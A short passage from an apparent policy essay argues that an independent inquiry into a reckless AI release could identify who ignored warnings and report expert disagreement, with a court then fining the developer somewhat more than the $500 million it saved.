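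An inquiry into a reckless AI release could likewise explain who ignored which warning and report the experts' disagreement about the risk without having to settle it. It should be independent, because a company investigating itself has reasons to be lenient. An inquiry alone would let the developer keep the $500 million it had saved. If the inquiry found recklessness, a court could add a fine somewhat larger than that saving, without having to estimate what the catastrophe would have cost.
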